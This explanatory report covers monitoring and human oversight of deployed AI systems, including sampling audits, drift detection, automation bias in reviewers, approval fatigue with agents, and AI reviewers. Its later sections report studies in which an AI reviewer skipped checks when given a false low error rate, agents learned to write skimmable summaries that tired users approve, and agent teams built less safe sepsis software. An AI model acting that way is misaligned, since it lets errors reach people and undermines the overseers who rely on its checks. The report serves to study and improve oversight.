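A checker who sees the AI's answer first may accept it without question, so the insurer should hide that answer where it can. The checker receives the claim file as it stood before the decision, decides the claim, writes down a reason, and only then sees what the system decided. It also helps to hide whether a case was picked at random or by an alert, because people may look harder for errors in a case that already seems suspicious.

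This takes about as long as deciding the claim from scratch, and it isn't always possible. For example, a checker has to read a decision letter to see whether it is missing findings, but can at least first list what the letter should contain.

Competent people will still disagree about some cases. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, the state marks its essays against a written rubric, with separate scores for the development of ideas and the use of standard English. Even with a rubric, two careful markers might differ by a point, so a one-point gap is weak evidence of a fault, while a six-point gap is much harder to explain as ordinary disagreement.

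A third person can settle disputes, but the result depends partly on which cases they see. In Utah, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's software recommended. They asked for more information on the rest, and a second doctor reviewed each request. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

The higher figure is probably too favourable. If a second doctor reviews only the cases where the first disagreed with the software, the agreement rate can rise but not fall. A fairer method would include some cases where the first doctor agreed, without telling the second doctor which were which. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review.

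Recording how much each disagreement matters is also useful. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months into the trial, the disputed cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A high rate of disagreement over harmless details may need less attention than a single dangerous renewal.

### Correcting the cases nobody sampled

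If six errors in a sample of 300 represent about 400 in the month, correcting only those six leaves nearly all of the wrong decisions in place. To find the others, the insurer needs to know what the errors have in common. Suppose four of the six involve the same type of medical invoice and were made after a system update on 3 March. The insurer can search the log for every claim with that type of invoice that the updated system handled, and decide them again.

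It then pays customers who received too little, tells them what went wrong, and decides whether to reclaim any overpayments. It should record each correction as a new entry so that the original decision stays in the log. The other two errors may have separate causes, or no cause that anyone can find. In Massachusetts, the testing contractor rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others in case the search had missed some.

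The cause of an error is easier to trace in software with fixed rules than in a language model. VA OIG attributed the problems with survivors' benefits to flaws in the automation rules and processes. It warned that the problems would recur until VA fixed those flaws, because the system applies its rules without human involvement. It found similar errors in further cases through November 2025. It also found that VA had checked the quality of automated claims less rigorously than that of traditional ones, and made three recommendations to VA's under secretary for benefits.

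With a language model, the insurer can run a faulty case several times on the same version and change one thing at a time, such as the instructions or a source document. If removing a particular document always eliminates the error, that document is probably part of the cause. If the error appears in only two runs out of ten, the insurer may need dozens of runs to tell whether a change has helped. The insurer should also run the corrected system on past claims that were decided properly, since a fix for one kind of invoice can cause errors in another.

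Fixing the checking process can take much longer. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined a tool that summarised the evidence in hypertension claims for the staff who decided them. The inspector general recommended better quality assurance for the summaries and the final decisions. VA OIG marked that recommendation as implemented in September 2025, almost two years after the report.

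## What does a periodic performance review examine, and how often is it needed?

An AI system can get worse without anyone changing it. The insurer's claims system might make 400 wrong decisions in January and 800 in June because a chain of clinics adopted a new invoice format. A checker who reopens a few claims would find some of these errors but might not realise that the rate had doubled. A periodic review can reveal the decline by comparing results over time.

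### What a review covers

| What the review examines | What it might reveal at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Outcomes against predictions | Most claims that the system marked as likely fraud were honest |
| Drift | The error rate has risen since the invoices changed |
| Differences between groups | The system wrongly refuses older customers twice as often as younger ones |
| Changes of use | Staff now use the fraud scores to set renewal prices |
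| Overrides and complaints | Handlers overturn far more refusals in one region than elsewhere |
| Provider's updates | The underlying model changed in May and nobody retested the system |
| Consequence rating | The average payment has tripled since the insurer rated the system |

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other US bank regulators use "outcomes analysis" to mean comparing a model's outputs with real-world results. A bank sets limits on acceptable performance, and if results stay outside them, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Suppose a model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, and 5% do. If the borrowers it rated as riskiest still default most often, the bank may only need to raise all the predictions. If they don't, the model probably needs rebuilding.

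The regulators also recommend monitoring whether a model still performs as expected when the bank's products, customers or markets change. If staff want to use a model for a new purpose, the bank should consider extra analysis and check whether its existing controls are enough. The same principles apply to models from a provider. A provider's test results usually come from other customers' data, so the bank needs its own outcomes analysis to find out whether the model suits its borrowers.

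If handlers at the insurer overturn fewer decisions than last year, checking a random sample of decisions can help show whether the system has improved or the handlers have stopped reading the files.

### How long a decline goes unnoticed

Suppose the insurer's error rate jumps from 2% to 4% while its checkers reopen 300 random claims a month. The insurer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled. The number of claims it has to check is approximately:

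*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the old error rate, *p*₁ is the new one, and the two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives about 390 claims. In that sample, the insurer would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm if it found 13 or more. Checking that many claims takes about 40 days, during which the system makes about 520 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

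A smaller decline in performance can do more damage before anyone notices it. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400 checked claims, or more than four and a half months. By then the system has made about 930 extra errors.

Checking 900 claims a month would cut the time to detect a doubled error rate to about 13 days and avoid roughly 350 of the 520 extra errors. At $8 a check and $600 an error, the larger sample costs $4,800 more each month and saves about $208,000 each time the error rate doubles. It therefore pays for itself if the rate doubles more than about once every three and a half years.

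These figures are somewhat optimistic. If checkers recognise only 70% of errors, detecting the doubling takes about 560 claims instead of 390. With about nine rounds of 390 checks a year, the insurer would also have a 37% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes. Cutting the chance of a false alarm to 1% per round would require about 600 claims each time, so a real doubling would go unnoticed for two months.

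### Calendar reviews and triggers

Nobody has established how often organisations should review AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists the right frequency among the field's open questions. SR 26-2 sets no interval either, but says the frequency of monitoring reports depends on the type of model, its materiality, and whether new data or methods have become available.

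The insurer can still work out how often to review from the harm it is willing to accept. If the error rate doubled, it could cause up to 4,800 extra errors before an annual review, or about 1,200 before a quarterly one. A monthly review would be faster, but 300 claims are too few to detect the doubling more than about two times in three.

The alternative is to start a review after a measure crosses a threshold, a serious incident or a model update. Updates are especially useful triggers because the insurer knows when the risk arises. It could check 390 claims in the week after an update, which would take about 33 hours of work. If the update had doubled the error rate, the insurer would probably find out after about 90 extra errors instead of 520.

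Triggers only work for things that somebody has decided to measure. They can also miss a slow decline if the insurer compares each month only with the one before. The error rate could rise from 2% to 4% in steps too small to raise an alarm, so the insurer should also compare results with those from the system's launch. A scheduled review lets the insurer ask questions that no alarm covers, such as whether staff have found a new use for the system. The insurer could reasonably hold a review every quarter and an extra one after each significant update.

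### When results take a year to arrive

The insurer can reopen a file to check whether a claim was decided correctly, but a bank may have to wait to find out whether a loan was a good decision. Suppose the bank counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within 12 months. If its model starts to misjudge applicants in January, the bank can't fully assess that month's loans until the following January. By then it has made another year of loans with the same model.

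Early signs can help reviewers spot problems before the final outcomes of loans are known. Missed payments in the first three months may predict later defaults, but some loans go bad without them. A sudden change in the kind of people who apply is a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't show that the predictions have become worse.

The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records can show that it approved too many bad loans but not that it refused too many good ones. To find out, it could approve a small random share of borderline applicants and accept some losses.

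### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

A review can also show that a system never worked well in a particular place. In 2018, Epic, which supplies patient-record software to hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

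*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figures. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of them. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis.

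Part of the disagreement was over which cases counted as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The original model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it may have partly relied on doctors who already suspected an infection. A local test before the model went live would probably have exposed these problems, and SR 26-2 says validation generally comes before a model's first use.

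In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems while the old version ran silently.

| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
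| AUC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, when the model caught 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better everywhere, but its performance varied a lot between hospitals. The score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

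A system already in use is also harder to review because it can influence the results used to judge it. If an alert prompts a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, the study is more likely to count that patient as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

Despite better evidence, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, according to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues.

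### Three kinds of oversight for one brain scanner

Hospitals need people who notice such problems and people who can act on them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where AI checks head CT scans for bleeding and other urgent conditions. They divide oversight into three layers, called real-time, systemic and compliance.

| Layer | Who does it | What they examine | When | What they can do |
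|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical (real-time) | The radiologist reading the scan | The AI's flags, compared with the image and the patient's history | Every case | Override the AI, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team |
| Organisational (systemic) | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents, sudden shifts or updates | Retrain, restrict or suspend the AI |
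| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose | Periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images cause the AI to raise false alarms. Each radiologist overrides a few a week and isn't concerned. The safety team, which sees everyone's overrides together, notices that nearly all of them come from the new scanner and suspends use of the AI on that scanner. A compliance officer might also find that staff use the AI on children though it is approved only for adults, a problem that might never show up in the alert rates.

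The layers depend on each other, because the safety team can't see a pattern in overrides that radiologists don't record. Gaube and colleagues also warn that averages can hide medically important errors, and that staff may come to accept recurring problems as normal. Their example shows how a hospital could assign the work, but they haven't measured whether hospitals that assign it this way catch more faults.

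### Why many organisations struggle to monitor AI

For NIST, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the general obstacles to monitoring AI after deployment into five groups:

- **Methods and tools.** Organisations lack trusted standards for what to measure, and good measures differ from one use to another.
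- **Visibility.** Deployers can't see inside a provider's model, and providers often don't know how customers use it. Employees may also use AI through personal accounts.
- **Pace of change.** Providers add features faster than customers can test them, and human checking is hard to expand at the same speed.
- **Incentives.** Competition rewards a quick launch, and companies have little reason to share reports of their own failures.
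- **Resources.** Monitoring is expensive, and qualified people are hard to find.

Performance reviews are particularly difficult because organisations often have no reliable set of correct answers to compare the system's outputs with, and some never measured how well it worked at the start. The insurer can solve both problems by having experienced handlers independently decide a few hundred claims at launch and again at each review. This is harder for a chatbot that answers open-ended questions, because experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

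User feedback is a poor substitute because, as one workshop participant pointed out, people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The workshops and papers show what specialists find difficult, but not how many organisations face each obstacle or which one causes the most harm.

### New York's annual bias audits

If organisations have little incentive to review their systems, the law can require them to. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results.

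The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a possible problem, but the city's law sets no minimum. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees.

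Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audit reports and found 44, covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

These numbers don't prove that the other companies broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to cover it, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) takes its title from this problem. Some employers may also have stopped using a tool or posted an audit where nobody could find it.

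The published audits have serious weaknesses. An employer can rely on data pooled from other companies, so its audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports, so comparing them would not reveal drift. Without version numbers, readers also could not easily tell whether a change in results came from the tool or from the applicants.

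Missing data can matter even more. If the tool in the example above had also rejected 100 people whose sex the employer didn't know, and all of them were women, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 200 = 20%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might fall below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like this, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race.

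Enforcement has been weak too. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but only if the city finds the violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the New York State Comptroller's review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When state auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency. The agency has agreed to most of the recommended improvements.

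### Wider duties in Europe and Illinois

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a written plan, but it doesn't set an interval for reviews. Deployers have to monitor the system as its instructions describe and pass relevant information to the provider. In practice, these requirements will take effect in December 2027, along with the other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

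A provider can combine evidence from many customers, which makes rare faults easier to find. If an error occurs once in 10,000 decisions, a deployer that makes 1,000 decisions a month might see it once in ten months, while a provider with 200 such customers could learn of about 20 cases a month if the deployers recognise and report them. However, the provider is reviewing its own product, so it has a commercial reason to interpret unclear results favourably.

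From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as the first of its kind in a US state. New York's experience suggests that the audits' usefulness will depend heavily on whether the state checks their quality as well as their existence. Developers release new models more than once a year, so an audit could describe a model that many customers have already replaced. The audits examine the developer, so an insurer that builds its claims system on an audited model will still have to measure that system's error rate.

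## Do reviewers catch the errors?

The hypothetical insurer's cost calculations were based on the assumption that its handlers recognise 70% of wrong decisions. In experiments, people have rarely done that well, and AI reviewers have problems of their own.

### How often people notice that the AI is wrong

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses an experiment on consultants that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published the same year. The experiment used a business problem that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who also received an overview of how to prompt it. Both groups with AI finished sooner. Lijo calculates that the time they saved was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes, which is longer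 than the whole task took without AI.

A 2023 laboratory study shows more directly how often people accept a wrong answer. Forty clinicians each read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, to decide whether a ligament had ruptured. In one round they saw an AI diagnosis with a confidence rating, and in the other they worked alone. Their average accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with the AI.

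The study's clinicians made 290 mistakes when they had the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the same clinician had diagnosed the scan correctly without it, a pattern that fits automation bias. The share of wrong AI diagnoses that clinicians accepted was lower. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those.

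The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Reviewers' own accounts are evidently a poor measure of whether they rely too much on a system.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, and the most experienced did so 45.5% of the time. The knee study's figure is also 45.5%, but this is a coincidence.

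In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. They knew the aid could be wrong and their gauges never were. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. On six others it failed to mention an event, and students using it missed an average of 2.4 of these events, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89.

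| Experiment | Reviewers | How often the AI or aid was wrong | Wrong outputs that didn't mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 40 clinicians | About 9% | About 67% |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Simulated flight | About 40 students | 6% gave a false instruction | About 35% |

These rates come from different tasks, so the gaps between them don't show which kind of reviewer is best. The clinicians in the knee study had an advantage because the researchers had told them how accurate the AI was and shown them examples of its mistakes. At a detection rate of 20%, the insurer's reviews would barely pay for themselves even on the riskiest fifth of claims.

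Reviewers in real work may also do worse than these figures suggest, because the insurer's system is wrong only 2% of the time and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes a related problem, calibration debt, in which each good result makes people rely on a system a little more, while serious failures may be too infrequent to correct that reliance.

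### Changing what the reviewer sees

Explaining each AI result may not help reviewers much in spotting the bad ones. In a University of Michigan experiment that Miliard describes in *JAMA research*, explanations did not meaningfully offset the effect of biased AI models on clinicians' diagnoses.

Another option is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to do harm. The knee researchers identified a range of AI outputs that were more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They estimated that withholding these would cut misled diagnoses by 41.7%. The estimate is probably optimistic, because they chose and tested the range on the same readings, and assumed that clinicians would answer exactly as they had without the AI when its output was withheld. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, Brown, Wrenn and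 colleagues (2026) explore a similar approach for healthcare predictions, which may be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others.

### Agents that keep asking for approval

AI agents often ask their user's permission before they act. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this arrangement wears users down. The user wants the agent to finish the job but is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. After many routine requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Somebody who has approved 199 harmless commands has little reason to read the 200th carefully, even though it could delete a database.

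Agents also produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the skill to judge it. Hasty approvals could make later errors harder to catch. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

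The position paper presents no new data, and some of its evidence for lost skills comes from users' own accounts and early studies. Critics could also reply that people learned how far to trust search engines and will adapt to agents too. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent expects the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan. That difference seems important, though nobody has yet shown how far practice can make up for it.

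One proposed remedy is to ask the user to review actions less often. A deployer can let the agent take low-risk actions freely, use software to check anything that doesn't need judgement, and group related actions so that the user reviews a whole piece of work at once.

### Does accountability make people check more?

Reviewers may be more careful if they have to answer for the result. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with automated aids. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

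The effect was weaker in professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots in airline-style cockpits, imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) similarly reports less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check.

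Later tests also had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to shortlist job applicants using an imperfect AI system. They warned some participants that the system could make errors, told others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest only general information. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. A deployer should therefore tell its reviewers what kinds of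 mistake its system makes, because telling them that they are responsible may achieve little.

Adding a second reviewer does not guarantee that errors will be caught either. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. But those crews worked together, so the result is weaker evidence about the EU AI Act's requirement that two people separately confirm remote biometric identifications.

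### Blame without control

Holding reviewers accountable is also unfair if they can't affect the result. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that a person with little control over a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. The safety driver who was criminally charged after Uber's fatal crash in Arizona may be an example.

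*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how a loss of control affects reviewers' sense of responsibility. In a simulation, 274 people oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

People with only one available action felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had less influence over the crash and knew less about the situation. The groups with more than one option did not differ significantly, so a deployer can apparently remove bad options without weakening the reviewer's sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not resolve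 the emergency.

The restriction to one action improved accuracy, but only because the simulated AI had already picked the right action in the first nine emergencies. The human then added nothing to the decision but could still be blamed for it. The participants weren't experts and faced no real consequences. The study also measured how responsible they felt, not how a court or an employer would treat them, so a reviewer who felt blameless could still lose their job.

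### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 oversight policies for the 2022 paper cited earlier for its warning that such policies can legitimise faulty algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't oversee algorithms as the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart. Green also argues that governments use flawed algorithms anyway because a human is supposed to review them, and that when one causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline worker.

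Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove the humans and let the algorithms run.

The experiments only partly support Green's first step. The radiologists in the mammogram study were poor overseers, but in the knee study clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Human oversight can work in some settings. This makes the second step more important, because a policy that merely requires a reviewer treats both settings as equally safe.

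Many replies to Green accept that untested oversight is worth little and try to improve it. They mainly propose testing reviewers, giving them reasonable workloads, and making sure they can stop the system. None answers Green's question of whether an agency should use the algorithm at all, and a careful reviewer can't fix a system whose purpose is unfair.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

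Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI system's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The insurer could mix 100 deliberately wrong results into its handlers' normal work and make sure none reached a customer. If the handlers caught 70, their estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 79%.

That would be enough to discover that reviewers catch only 20% of errors, but not to determine whether the insurer's rate was 66% or 70%. Reviewing every claim would lose the insurer money at 66% and save it money at 70%. An estimate accurate to within two percentage points would require about 2,000 planted errors. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so it is better to copy past mistakes than to invent obvious ones.

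Other measurements can show when reviewers are paying less attention. Reviewers may spend less time on each case while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information in higher-stakes cases. They may also override the system less often, in which case planted errors can show whether they have stopped checking properly.

All of this involves watching employees closely, and managers could misuse the data to judge performance. If handlers know the company rewards overrides, they may start changing correct decisions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

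Testing can reveal that a reviewer is tired or unskilled, but it doesn't make the work manageable. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to targets that reward speed over scrutiny. Reviewers should not benefit personally from approving the output, and they need the authority to stop the system without permission from a manager whose bonus depends on keeping it running.

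### Checklists or experiments?

Regulators face the same question when they decide whether a company's oversight is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act.

| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor examines | Whether reviewers had training and a warning about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button | Whether reviewers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly |
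| Main advantage | Cheap and easy to repeat | Measures whether oversight works |
| Main weakness | A company can pass with reviewers who miss most errors | Expensive, needs expert staff, and may not apply to other workplaces |

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a company with good paperwork and poor reviewers would clearly pass the checklist, so its reviewers would not be tested. It would be safer to require at least a small test for any system that could do serious harm.

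Such a test can be cheap where the right answers are known. Reviewing 100 planted errors at $8 each would take $800 of the insurer's review budget, plus the work of preparing them. Testing whether reviewers catch unfair decisions is much harder, because experts disagree about what counts as fair and some definitions conflict. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff.

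### AI reviewers when errors are rare

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still decide not to look. Lijo sets out a simple model of how much checking is worthwhile for a human or an AI reviewer. Let *q* be the error rate, *t* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, *r* the minutes needed to repair it, and *H* the minutes that a missed error costs later. Checking pays only if the error rate is above a threshold:

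*q*₀ = *t* ÷ (*H* − *r*)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is *t* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀) minutes. If *t* is 5, *r* is 10 and *H* is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes on each piece of work if 10% of it is wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% is wrong. In both cases, about 0.85% of the work still goes out with an error. Under this model, a better AI system saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, until its error rate falls below the threshold and its work should no longer be checked.

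The result depends on the reviewer knowing the true error rate. If 10% of the work is wrong but the reviewer believes only 1% is, checking time falls to less than a minute and about 8.5% of the work goes out with an error.

Lijo tested part of this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, some with one planted error. The reviewer could look up the figures in company filings, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

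The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, instead of adjusting its effort gradually as the model predicts. When Lijo truthfully gave the error rate as 2%, about three-quarters of the reviews involved no lookups. At 10% or more, every review was complete. But when Lijo gave the rate as 3% when it was really 30%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and an error got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. An added instruction to treat the claimed record as unverified barely helped.

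The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it failed only when it didn't look one up. The experiment tested one model with explicit costs in its instructions, and it didn't directly test people. Still, the result is a reason for deployers not to put a provider's advertised error rate in an AI reviewer's instructions unless they have measured the rate themselves.

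### Choosing a reviewer without checking every answer

A model that is good at a task may be bad at reviewing others' work on it. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that each answered 803 of the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Each model then reviewed answers from a third model, which had got 786 right.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final number correct |
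|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 786 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Review by Haiku 4.5 was worse than no review. Haiku 4.5 found slightly more errors than the other model, but it also changed far more correct answers. A deployer that compared only the models' own scores, or only the errors they caught, would have missed this.

To choose between two reviewers, a deployer needs verified answers, which can be expensive. It needs them only for cases where the reviewers disagree, because reviewers that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. Suppose the insurer has two AI reviewers decide whether to pay 1,000 claims, and they disagree on 50. An expert has to check only those 50, and can stop once one reviewer has been right 25 times, because the other can then do no better than tie. Bui and Mai extend this rule to larger groups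 of reviewers and to cases where the reviews themselves cost money.

On held-out multiple-choice questions, procedures chosen with the method were 2.94 percentage points more accurate than those chosen with the models' own scores. The method made no difference to accuracy on a set of numerical reports.

The savings have a drawback, because the method shows which reviewer is more accurate but not how accurate either one is. In a study of 48 forecasts about electricity demand in Singapore, two procedures disagreed on only five, and checking those five proved that the two procedures were equally accurate. A full check showed that each was right on only eight of the 48, so they had agreed on at least 35 wrong answers.

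### Why a reviewer may repeat the system's mistakes

If the insurer checks its claims system with a second AI system, the benefit depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 2% of the month's 20,000 claims, or 400. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 8 claims. If they shared half their mistakes, both would be wrong on 200.

Two systems built on the same model are likely to share many mistakes because they share the same training. If the model gets a term on a medical invoice wrong, it will probably get it wrong again as a reviewer and miss the error. A reviewer that reads the first answer before producing its own may also be biased towards that answer, even if the reviewer is a different model.

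Language models vary from run to run, so a second run of the same model may catch a slip, such as a figure copied from the wrong line. It can also help if the reviewer has evidence that the first system lacked. But a different model, access to the original documents and occasional human checks of cases where both systems agree would do more to expose shared mistakes.

### When a team of agents leaves safety to someone else

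Adding more agents can also make each one less likely to act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which every agent used the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

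Teams of one manager and eight programmers made the less safe choice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other advanced models but small for two less capable ones. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so the gap didn't always grow with capability.

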